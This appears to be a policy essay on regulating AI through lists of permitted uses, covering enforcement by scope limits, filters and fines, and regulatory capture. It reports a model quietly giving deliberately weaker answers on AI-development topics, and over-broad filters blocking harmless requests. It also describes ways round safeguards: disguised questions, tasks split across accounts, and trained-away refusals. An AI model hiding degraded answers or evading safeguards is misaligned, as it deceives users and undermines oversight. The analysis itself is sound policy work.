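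The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the conflict between the instructions and the patient's interests remains. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld the advice about naloxone while somebody stopped breathing. The same problem arises with the maths tutor and the girl who hurts herself. Both cases suggest that a regulator should not treat every answer outside the approved use as a failure.

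Companies usually say in their terms that a chatbot is not for medical advice, but whether this should settle its intended use is now disputed. *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile, 2026), an article for a Harvard health law centre, argues that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about chatbots that imitate therapists.

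Their case is strongest for a product with "health" in its name. It is weaker for a general chatbot whose maker never mentions medicine, and a rule based on promotion doesn't work there. The company can see from its own data that millions of people ask about their symptoms, but if AI law copied the FDA's 2021 position, that knowledge alone would not make medical advice an intended use.

### Article 25: whoever changes the purpose becomes the provider

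The EU AI Act deals with some changes of use by moving legal responsibility to whoever makes the change. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. This explicitly includes changes to general purpose systems.

Suppose a firm with 40 employees buys a general chatbot for writing emails, and a manager starts using it to score job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the firm has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, though most firms that size will not know it. Once the rules apply in December 2027, the firm would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a model it did not build.

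The original provider stops being responsible for that particular system but has to help. The 2026 amendments specify that it must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This is a sensible way to get the developer's knowledge of the model to the deployer, who knows the use.

However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The small firm would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them. A developer that wants to sell to employers has a reason to cooperate anyway, but a developer that earns little from them can add the sentence.

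Article 25 also depends on knowing the original purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern. If a developer says its model is for "assistance with a wide range of tasks", it is not obvious that using it to score applicants changes its purpose.

These rules mostly don't cover private users, because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who asks a chatbot about his chest pain at home does not become a provider, nor should he, but this may leave nobody responsible for that use.

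### Three rules for unlisted uses of AI

A use-by-use regime for AI could forbid only the promotion of unlisted uses, as drug law does, forbid the uses themselves, as pesticide law does, or leave them to licensed professionals, as veterinary law does. The choice matters most when an approved model is good enough that people are tempted to use it for unlisted purposes. In the table, medical advice, hiring and hive inspections are all unlisted and have no exemption.

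| Use of a general model | Forbid only promotion | Forbid unlisted use | Allow it to licensed professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks about his own chest pain | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A doctor asks about her patient's chest pain | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful, at the doctor's responsibility |
| An employer scores job applicants | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful, because recruiters have no licence |
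| A beekeeper plans hive inspections | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Forbidding only the promotion of unapproved uses would let users discover what a model is good for. It would also let a company get approval for whichever use was easiest to get approved, such as drafting letters, and then sell a model that people used for everything. Livingston's worry about incentives is more serious for AI than for drugs, because a drug company needs to persuade doctors, while people can use a chatbot for unapproved purposes without any promotion.

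In the US, this rule would also be vulnerable in court. The Caronia ruling depended on off-label use being lawful. If AI law left unlisted uses lawful but banned companies from truthfully describing them, a developer could make Caronia's argument. The First Amendment does not protect advertising for an illegal activity, so a ban on promotion would be easier to defend if the law also banned the use.

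Making every unlisted use an offence by the user would be far worse. Hundreds of millions of people would break the law every week, mostly without knowing it, and the man with chest pain might decide not to ask anyone. Pesticide law is a better model for organisations that use AI on other people. When an employer scores applicants with an unapproved tool, the applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes without having agreed to the risk. It is also more reasonable to expect an employer to read a list of permitted uses before buying a tool than to expect a patient to read one before asking about symptoms at night.

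Leaving unlisted uses to professionals works best in medicine, where doctors can lose their licence and can note the use in the patient's record. The permission should cover only the professional's own field, because a lawyer isn't trained to read X-rays. Professionals should also have to record why they used the model, just as Quebec's doctors record why they prescribe a drug. Without those records, nobody could find out which unlisted uses were going badly.

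But professionals are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Radley and colleagues found that three quarters of off-label use had little or no scientific support, even though doctors wrote all of those prescriptions. The rule would also shut out people who have no professional to ask, such as the villagers without a doctor, who may benefit most from the model's advice.

The best arrangement would probably let professionals use a model for unlisted purposes in their own field, bar organisations from using it for unlisted purposes that affect other people's jobs, money or health, and never make it an offence for a private user to ask a question. It would also make the company responsible for answering foreseeable questions safely, including by telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance.

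A company may still know about a popular unlisted use and prefer not to apply for approval. The cap on off-label use that the Second Circuit suggested for drugs might work better for AI. Livingston objected that nobody could count off-label prescriptions without data from countless doctors, but AI companies already sort samples of their own conversations by subject. A statute could require a company to apply for approval once an unlisted use in a sensitive field passed, say, 1 percent of its conversations. If one in ten concerned health, as in the conversations that Rutgers studied, the company would be at ten times the limit and could no longer say that its product was not for medical advice. Because the company would have an obvious reason to classify medical questions, such as those about chest pain, as "wellness", the regulator would have to draw the sample and sort it itself.

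## Enforcing a list of permitted AI uses: methods, errors and costs

Enforcing a list of permitted AI uses requires someone to detect the unlisted ones. Drug inspectors can visit factories and pharmacies. A list of AI uses can be enforced at five points, each of which reveals different information.

| Where | What shows up there | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which subjects the model learns | What people later do with that knowledge |
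| Filters on requests and answers | The text of a conversation | The user's purpose, and what happens after the answer |
| Customer checks | Who the customer is and what it plans to do | What its staff actually do, and fake accounts |
| Contracts with businesses that build on the model | The product a business promises to build | Later changes that the business doesn't mention |
| Penalties on users | Cases that someone reports or an inspector finds | Nearly everything else |

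Limits set early in a model's development are the hardest to get around, but they distinguish poorly between uses. A model that never learned virology can't help either a terrorist or a vaccine researcher with it. By contrast, an inspector who visits an employer can establish exactly how it scored its job applicants, but she can visit only a few employers.

### Telling a model to stay on topic

The cheapest method is to assign a general model a specific job and have it refuse all other requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this on small open models. One was to write the limit into the model's standing instructions. Others were to train the model on examples of refusals, on pairs of better and worse answers, or with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing of forbidden requests. The paper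 also tested a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal state and decides whether to let a request through.

In one test, the model had several permitted tasks and also faced kinds of task that were not in its training. The reported figures are averages, and results varied widely between tasks.

| Method | Language tasks permitted: unfamiliar tasks refused | Language tasks permitted: permitted tasks wrongly refused | Maths and programming permitted: unfamiliar tasks refused | Maths and programming permitted: permitted tasks wrongly refused |
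|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| Examples of refusals | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Pairs of answers | 54% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
| Probe | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |

Most of the trained methods refused nearly all the forbidden tasks they had seen in training. They were much worse at refusing unfamiliar ones, which is a serious weakness for enforcing a default ban.

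Larger models have a similar problem when users disguise their requests. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 open models 21 narrow jobs and asked them exam questions unrelated to those jobs. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99 percent of relevant questions and refused 99 percent of plainly irrelevant ones. When the researchers reworded the irrelevant questions to look like part of the job, it refused only 29 percent. A Mistral model refused 76 percent of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27 percent of the relevant ones.

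Reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably, and newer models may do better. The exam questions were also harmless. But Lei and colleagues argue that a model unable to recognise an obviously irrelevant question is unlikely to follow more complicated rules.

### Leaving the ability out

All of these methods leave the forbidden skill in the model, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use it fully. Developers can try to remove a skill from a finished model, but a little further training often restores it. It would be safer to sell the law firm a model that was trained on contracts and never on chest pain.

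Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found two obstacles to building a narrow model. One is that a narrow skill may depend on broader ones. They trained small neural networks on an artificial puzzle that combined four simpler puzzles. When the training data included the simpler puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, but none of 40 learned it from the combined puzzle alone, even after two billion examples. A model meant only for contracts may similarly have to learn a lot besides contracts, although Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without being trained on a wide range of text.

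The other obstacle is that a general model doesn't store each skill separately. The researchers cut neurons out of a small Llama model and retrained what was left on Python code. After enough retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports more success at removing single skills from a model of the same size, across 24 language tasks. Removing a skill usually did moderate damage to the model's general ability, but the damage was greater for some tasks that involve writing at length, because these rely on circuits the model also uses for many other things.

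A newer approach separates the skills during training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. Virology papers always update the virology module but only sometimes update the shared core. The company can then switch the module off for customers who don't need virology. With four modules, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

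The researchers measured the loss of ability by estimating what fraction of an ordinary model's training would give the same performance. In a test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on special topics whose modules were on, which is equivalent to stopping an ordinary model's training 5 or 6 percent early. The model scored 0.61 on one topic when that topic's module was off. The score stayed well above zero because a model trained on English can predict much of a story on any subject.

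Roland and colleagues then trained a larger model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It performed about as well as five models, each trained without the forbidden material, and took a fifth as much computation to train. The gap in performance between permitted and forbidden subjects widened as the models grew to 5 billion parameters. They have not tested the method on the largest commercial models, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would undo the separation.

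Even if the method works at full scale, it separates subjects rather than uses. A programmer and a thief looking for security holes would both need the same cybersecurity module, and a hospital model that can summarise records could still suggest diagnoses.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos by application

AI companies already restrict some uses by combining filters with customer checks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Under the previous model's version of the scheme, life scientists got looser limits on biology, but all other safeguards stayed in place.

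This is fairly close to use-by-use approval, with the company acting as regulator. The main difference is that Anthropic blocks a few subjects and allows everything else, whereas a positive list would block everything not on it. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said its filters activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

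The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for forbidden requests and answers. When a filter is triggered, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic first set the biology filter to block almost everything, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped halfway through a task.

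In August the company rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The filter still has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very probably harmless but similar to dangerous ones.

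A month later, users of the company's coding agent could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let people use Fable to find security holes, though not to write code that exploits them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could be the new pattern for releases, with companies having to address customers' complaints as well as offer a smarter model.

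A company can change its own limits this quickly because nobody else has to agree. Under a statutory list, a filter could become more precise in a month, but the regulator would have to decide on any change to the uses it permits.

A list of permitted uses would also make it harder to pass blocked requests to a weaker model. This works for Anthropic because its aim is to withhold the strongest model's abilities. If the law forbids unlisted medical advice, the weaker model could not give it either without its own approval, so a wrongly flagged user might get no answer.

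Users at least need to know when a limit applies. When Fable 5 came out, its 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) describes a backlash that began within hours, because users could receive a deliberately poor answer without knowing it. A legal regime should require refusals to be visible, because users can't appeal a refusal they don't know about.

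Customer checks establish who a customer is, but not how its employees will use the model. People also evade them. Anthropic says that those who try to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Governments have begun to take an interest in which customers get the strongest models, which raises different questions from a list of permitted uses.

A developer can pass its limits on by contract to the businesses that build on its model, and cut off those that break them. But a hospital that promised to have doctors read every discharge letter can stop doing so without the developer noticing, because its requests to the model look the same. Limits can also differ between sellers of the same model. Anthropic updated its biology filter on its own products on 6 August, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a while the model's limits depended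 on where a customer bought it.

A determined person can also evade filters by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless and spreading them over several accounts or several companies' models. No single company would then have enough of the conversation to recognise the task.

### The arithmetic of a filter

ChatGPT users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Suppose 1 percent of 2.5 billion daily messages are for unlisted uses and all of those are harmful. Suppose also that a filter catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other messages.

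Unlisted messages: 2.5 billion × 1% = 25 million

Caught: 25 million × 95% = 23.75 million

Missed: 25 million − 23.75 million = 1.25 million

Wrongly flagged: 2.475 billion × 1% = 24.75 million

Total flagged: 23.75 million + 24.75 million = 48.5 million

About half of the flagged messages are therefore mistakes, even though the filter is right about 99 percent of all messages. A person who sends 20 permitted messages a day would be wrongly blocked about once every five days. This filter is also better than any method Yunis and colleagues tested on unfamiliar tasks. If it wrongly refused 19 percent of permitted messages, as their probe did on language tasks, it would block 470 million of them a day.

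Suppose the regulator has approved fewer uses, so that 30 percent of messages are unlisted. The same 25 million are harmful, and the other 725 million are harmless requests, such as help planning hive inspections. The filter catches 95 percent of each kind.

Caught: 750 million × 95% = 712.5 million

Wrongly flagged: 1.75 billion × 1% = 17.5 million

Total flagged: 712.5 million + 17.5 million = 730 million

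Only 2.4 percent of the filter's flags are now mistakes under the law, but about 706 million of the messages it blocks, or 97 percent, are harmless. A much better filter, which catches 99.9 percent of unlisted uses and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of listed ones, would block even more harmless messages.

| Messages per day | 1% unlisted | 30% unlisted | 30% unlisted, much better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
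| Flagged | 48.5 million | 730 million | 751 million |
| Harmless but blocked | 24.75 million | 706 million | 726 million |
| Harmful but missed | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 25,000 |

The better filter catches nearly all the harmful messages, which could matter a great deal if some of them are very dangerous. But only a longer list can reduce the number of harmless messages that the law requires the filter to block. Under the longer list, even a poor filter that wrongly flagged 5 percent of permitted messages would block about 124 million harmless ones, less than a fifth of the number that a good filter blocks under the shorter list.

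The length of the list therefore matters more to ordinary users than the accuracy of the filter. If the regulator were slow to approve minor uses, the companies enforcing its rules would also lose customers by correctly blocking those uses, and might prefer less accurate filters.

### What a fine has to cost

Penalties can reach uses that filters miss, but they deter people only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

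Suppose a firm with 40 employees saves $20,000 a year by scoring job applicants with an unapproved tool. If inspectors catch one in 200 such firms each year, the fine has to exceed $4 million ($20,000 ÷ 0.005) to deter the firm, and a fine that large would probably bankrupt it. If they catch one in five, the fine only has to exceed $100,000. Large companies can pay larger fines, but they also gain more from violations. With a one in four chance of detection, even a penalty the size of GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion deters only violations that gain a company less than $750 million.

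Raising the chance of detection takes money. The FDA's budget is roughly $7 billion a year, and over $1 billion of that pays for field work such as inspections and import checks. Checking what people do with AI could cost more than the whole agency. If a person spent one minute on each of the 48.5 million messages that the filter flags every day under the longer list, the reviews would take about 295 million hours of work a year.

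48.5 million × 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 295 million hours a year

295 million ÷ 1,800 ≈ 164,000 full-time reviewers

At $30 an hour, that comes to about $8.9 billion a year for one company's product. In practice the company would use a second AI system to check most of the flags. That would be far cheaper, but the second system might well repeat the first one's mistakes.

Even a well-funded agency struggles to stop sales of an unapproved product that customers badly want. In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several websites selling weight-loss drugs, including retatrutide, an experimental drug that Eli Lilly was still testing and no regulator had approved. The sellers labelled their products "for research use", a disclaimer much like a line in a chatbot's terms saying that it isn't for medical advice. But the FDA concluded from their websites that they intended the products for people. Other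 sites were still selling retatrutide the following year.

A list that left out popular uses of AI would probably create a similar market. People used to asking a chatbot about their symptoms would look for one that still answered. Drug sellers have to make or import their product and post it to each customer, so inspectors can seize it, but an AI seller can serve customers from abroad without shipping anything.

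### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are harder still to police. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer's filters, customer checks and records are on its own servers and don't come with the download. A user can also train away the model's refusals.

Limits on one company's product therefore do less if an open model can perform the same task. After someone reported a way to get Fable 5 to help with hacking, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Many less capable models could find the same security flaws. Fable had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of models whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes. The task was fairly easy, and Anthropic concluded that it revealed none of the advanced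 abilities that set its strongest models apart. But the result suggests that filters can delay misuse of the most advanced skills and do little to prevent misuse of skills that many models already have.

A list can be enforced in five places, but only training and penalties on users still work once the model's weights are public. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could remove the modules for dangerous subjects before publishing. Their models resisted attempts to restore the missing skills using about half a million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant material, but the researchers expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover some of those skills.

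A strict default ban would in effect prohibit publishing the weights of any capable general model, because the publisher could not limit users to the approved list. It would also stop harmless work that depends on published weights, including safety research outside the large companies, and it would do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

The gap is serious but not total. Large models need expensive hardware, so most people would still use a copy hosted by a company, and the government could require hosting companies in its own country to use filters. It could also penalise an employer for scoring applicants with an unapproved model, wherever the model came from. Those left outside the rules would mostly be people with the skill and money to run their own copy, who are probably the people a government would worry about most.

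### The privacy cost

Deciding whether a message is for a listed use requires reading it. An automated filter can do this without storing anything, but enforcement needs records so that someone can check a disputed flag or notice a pattern over several days.

Businesses objected to this when Fable 5 appeared. Forrester noted that the company required all traffic to be retained for 30 days, which is awkward for a law firm with confidential files or a hospital with patients' records. In August, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) cited a Reuters report that business customers would be able to keep these records in their own cloud storage. The newsletter pointed out that the copy would still be compulsory.

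Anthropic announced the new system in September and said it gave customers the same privacy as keeping no data. That is somewhat overstated, because the system still stores data, but the change does keep confidential files off the developer's servers. By default, the customer also carries out any human review. This is reasonable when the customer wants to catch a rogue employee, but it works badly for enforcing a list of permitted uses, because an employer that scores applicants with an unapproved tool would be reviewing its own offence.

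Private users have more to lose from false alarms. Under the longer list, nearly 25 million permitted messages a day would be wrongly flagged, many of them about health, money or relationships. If the company sent those to human reviewers, strangers would read them. The girl who confides in her maths tutor might keep quiet if she thought an official could read her messages.

A regulator that wants to know what a company's product is used for can get by with much less. For its study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI analysed 1.5 million conversations with a method that it describes as privacy-preserving. If a regulator drew 10,000 conversations at random, with names and other identifying details removed, and 1 percent were for an unlisted use, the margin of error would be about

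1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether a company is well over a 1 percent limit, and it makes detection almost certain, so the fine would only have to be somewhat larger than the company's gain. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described an unusual illness or a small workplace, so the regulator would still need strict rules on who may read the sample.

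Sampling is unlikely to catch rare but dangerous requests. If 25 of the 2.5 billion messages in a day were serious requests for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 10,000 would have about a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them. A company therefore has to filter every message for a few subjects like this and keep some records. That is easier to justify than doing the same for every use the regulator has not yet approved.

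## Regulatory capture

Sampling conversations and fining companies will only work if the regulator wants to enforce the list in the public interest, and companies have strong reasons to change what it wants. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Any AI regulator would be at risk, but one that decided on each use separately would give companies many more chances to influence it.

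### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The classic theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971), who studied how industries and occupations use the state's powers to make themselves richer, for example by getting subsidies or keeping out competitors. He concluded that regulation of an industry is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, he expected industry to win because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise lobbying and campaign donations more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

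Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone using this method will almost certainly find a culprit. They cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads, because its commission would come to share the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one lawyer expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture happened.

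Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test. Someone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and took action that plausibly caused much of it. According to the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets this test without controversy. The public interest is especially hard to define because, as Engstrom (2013) points out, people can present virtually any policy as serving it. Some real capture will therefore fail the test, but without a test, "capture" can mean any decision that a company likes.

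Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, suppose that a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and that capture causes a further loss C. In the simplest version, capture is weak as long as

B − K − C > 0

because the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong if the total falls below zero. Suppose a regime brings $100 billion in benefits, costs $60 billion and loses $25 billion to capture. The public still gains $15 billion, so it makes sense to repair the regime and not to scrap it. ProMarket similarly argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regime. But a default ban on AI uses would have unusually high costs, because it also forbids harmless uses that nobody has got round to approving. If the costs were $90 billion, the same amount of capture would leave the public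 $15 billion worse off than with no regime at all.

### Fees and deadlines

Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in recent years these fees have covered about two thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. A company pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, so a refusal doesn't cost the agency money. The industry's influence comes mostly from negotiating with the FDA every five years, when the fees are renewed, over matters such as review speed. The AI Now Institute says the agency also has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which could give them leverage.

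Reviews got faster, but it is less clear whether they got worse. GAO found that the median time to approve a new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were much more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, perhaps because reviewers had rushed. The FDA disputed their data, though a follow-up study in 2012 found a similar pattern. But by GAO's figures, safety withdrawals barely changed, from 3.1 percent of new drugs in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after.

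Even if the deadlines did some harm, they would be hard to call capture, because patients had demanded faster reviews as loudly as companies had. Reviewing products without charging companies also has problems. The FDA charges no fee for a food additive petition, and it takes far longer to review one than the law allows.

### Jobs, data and small rivals

Many reviewers later work for the companies they used to regulate. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. This doesn't show that they were lenient with any company, since a person who knows the FDA's rules is useful to any drug company.

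Studies of other agencies disagree about whether officials go easier on potential employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, found that those who left for private law firms had on average been tougher, perhaps because winning hard cases impresses employers. The patent office is probably the better guide for AI, because a patent examiner, like a reviewer of AI uses, decides one company's application at a time with little publicity.

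The regulator also relies on the applicant's data. Moss and Carpenter describe how this can tilt decisions without bribery. Officials who spend their days with an industry's experts may come to share its outlook, which is known as cultural capture. Or a product may be so complicated that only the company has the information to judge it, and an honest regulator has to rely on what the company says. The second case can look like capture from outside, even if no regulator could have done better.

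The FDA partly protects itself from capture by getting detailed trial data and rerunning the analysis. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) notes that European regulators used to accept summaries instead. The FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale. Carpenter cites research on drugs approved from 2013 to 2016, which found that companies were late with more than seven in ten of their follow-up commitments and reports by the end of 2020.

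The cost of approval can protect large companies from small ones. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that large drug companies can bear the FDA's demands for proof far better than small innovators can. Suppose the evidence for one AI use costs $2 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could pay for 50 uses with 1 percent of that revenue, while a start-up with $4 million in revenue would spend half of it on one use.

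Large companies do have this advantage, but that doesn't prove they arranged it. Even a regulator that hasn't been captured may decide faster on a company it knows well, because it has less to find out. The FDA's list of AI devices includes 740 manufacturers, so cheap approval also seems to let small companies in. A regulator that wanted better evidence than those small companies provide would have to accept having fewer of them in the market or help them pay for the evidence.

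### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, shows how hard it is to prove capture even after a congressional investigation. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both of its phase 3 trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. Seven months later it announced that one had succeeded, based on more data. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group.

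FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on the data for aducanumab, and the two wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. An FDA statistician disagreed with the document's favourable view of the drug. In November 2020 the advisers voted on whether the successful trial could count as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

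The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which requires only a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and accepted the clearing of amyloid as that endpoint. Three advisers resigned. The label at first covered all Alzheimer's patients, although the trials had enrolled only people with early-stage disease. The FDA narrowed it a month later. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. About 35 percent of high-dose patients in the trials had shown brain swelling on scans, mostly without symptoms.

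Two House committees investigated the FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm for 18 months and concluded in December 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities". The FDA had counted at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges with Biogen in a single year, and its staff hadn't kept proper records of many of them. The agency had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then approved it through the accelerated route after only three weeks of review under that route. Medicare had refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, so few patients took it. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

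The approval of aducanumab meets most of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The public has an interest in keeping expensive, risky drugs off the market unless there is good evidence that they help, the FDA moved away from that standard, and Biogen worked hard to get the approval. But it is uncertain how much Biogen's efforts caused the decision. Patient groups had also pressed for approval, and some officials seem to have sincerely believed that people with a fatal disease and few treatments should have the choice. That may have been cultural capture or bad judgement.

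### The regulator's reputation

Carpenter's own account of the FDA, in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, is quite different from Stigler's. The agency's power depends on what doctors, scientists, patients and politicians think of it, so it guards its reputation. Kelsey's handling of thalidomide made the FDA famous for protecting the public, and approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation. The agency as a whole therefore has the same reason to be too cautious as its individual officials, while most applicants want the opposite.

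The FDA's record with its advisers fits this account fairly well. A study of advisers' votes from 2008 to 2015 found that the agency disagreed with them about a fifth of the time and was stricter in about three quarters of those cases. Concern for its reputation can also make an agency act faster when the people waiting are organised and visible. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988, and the agency soon sped up access to drugs for the disease. Alzheimer's patients may have had a similar effect on the aducanumab decision.

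An AI regulator that cared about its reputation would probably be too strict with uses that could cause a widely reported death, such as medical advice, and too lax with uses whose harm is slow and spread across many people. If thousands of people were denied job interviews because a model scored them badly, the press would not report each case.

### Political pressure

Politicians can also sway a regulator's decisions, with or without help from industry. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, and a federal judge later called her decision politically motivated. In 2009 the FDA admitted that pressure from members of Congress had influenced its clearance of Menaflex, a knee implant whose maker was based in their state. Moss and Carpenter cite research which found that political appointees affected a mine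 safety agency's actions, beyond the influence of mining companies.

Use-by-use approval would give a government an easy way to punish an AI company it disliked. It could delay the company's applications without banning anything. Some remedies for capture would make this worse. For example, a regulator funded by Congress instead of companies is less dependent on the industry, but politicians can threaten its budget.

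### Many small decisions, and professions guarding their work

Stigler's argument about small groups applies especially well to a list of permitted uses. Suppose a tool that gives mortgage advice has a fault that costs its 4 million users $10 a year each, or $40 million in total, and that approval is worth $20 million a year to the maker. The maker could sensibly spend a few million dollars on lawyers and lobbyists, while a user has little reason to give up an afternoon to save $10.

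Publicity can make up for some of this. Moss and Carpenter cite research on cases where weak interests beat well-organised ones after the press ran horror stories. For example, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after reports about contamination at Love Canal in New York. But even the smaller system in the earlier estimate would produce 1,000 files a year, or about 20 a week, and journalists would ignore nearly all of them.

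The most valuable changes might also look trivial. If an entry lets a hospital send out letters that "a doctor has checked", changing the words to "a doctor can check" would remove the main safeguard and save hospitals a lot of money, but few people outside the industry would notice.

Professions have their own reasons to lobby. Stigler's theory covered occupations as well as industries, and licensing boards are an example. North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held most of the seats, sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law.

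A positive list, which bans every use that has not been approved, would make it easier for professions to protect themselves from competition with AI. Lawyers who wanted to stop AI from drafting wills would normally have to persuade a legislature to ban it. Under a positive list they would only have to delay its approval, perhaps by asking for one more study. The request might be justified, because a mistake in a will may go unnoticed until the client is dead. The regulator should take evidence on such errors from lawyers but not let them decide the application, and it should compare AI-drafted wills with what people have now, which for many is no will.

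### The dispute over AI companies

People accuse AI companies of capture both for weakening regulation and for trying to expand it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak rules, no rules or rules that emphasised the wrong goals. Moss and Carpenter call the weakening of regulation "corrosive" capture, and think it is now probably much more common than industry efforts to expand regulation. The interviews record the experts' opinions and don't measure how much influence companies have.

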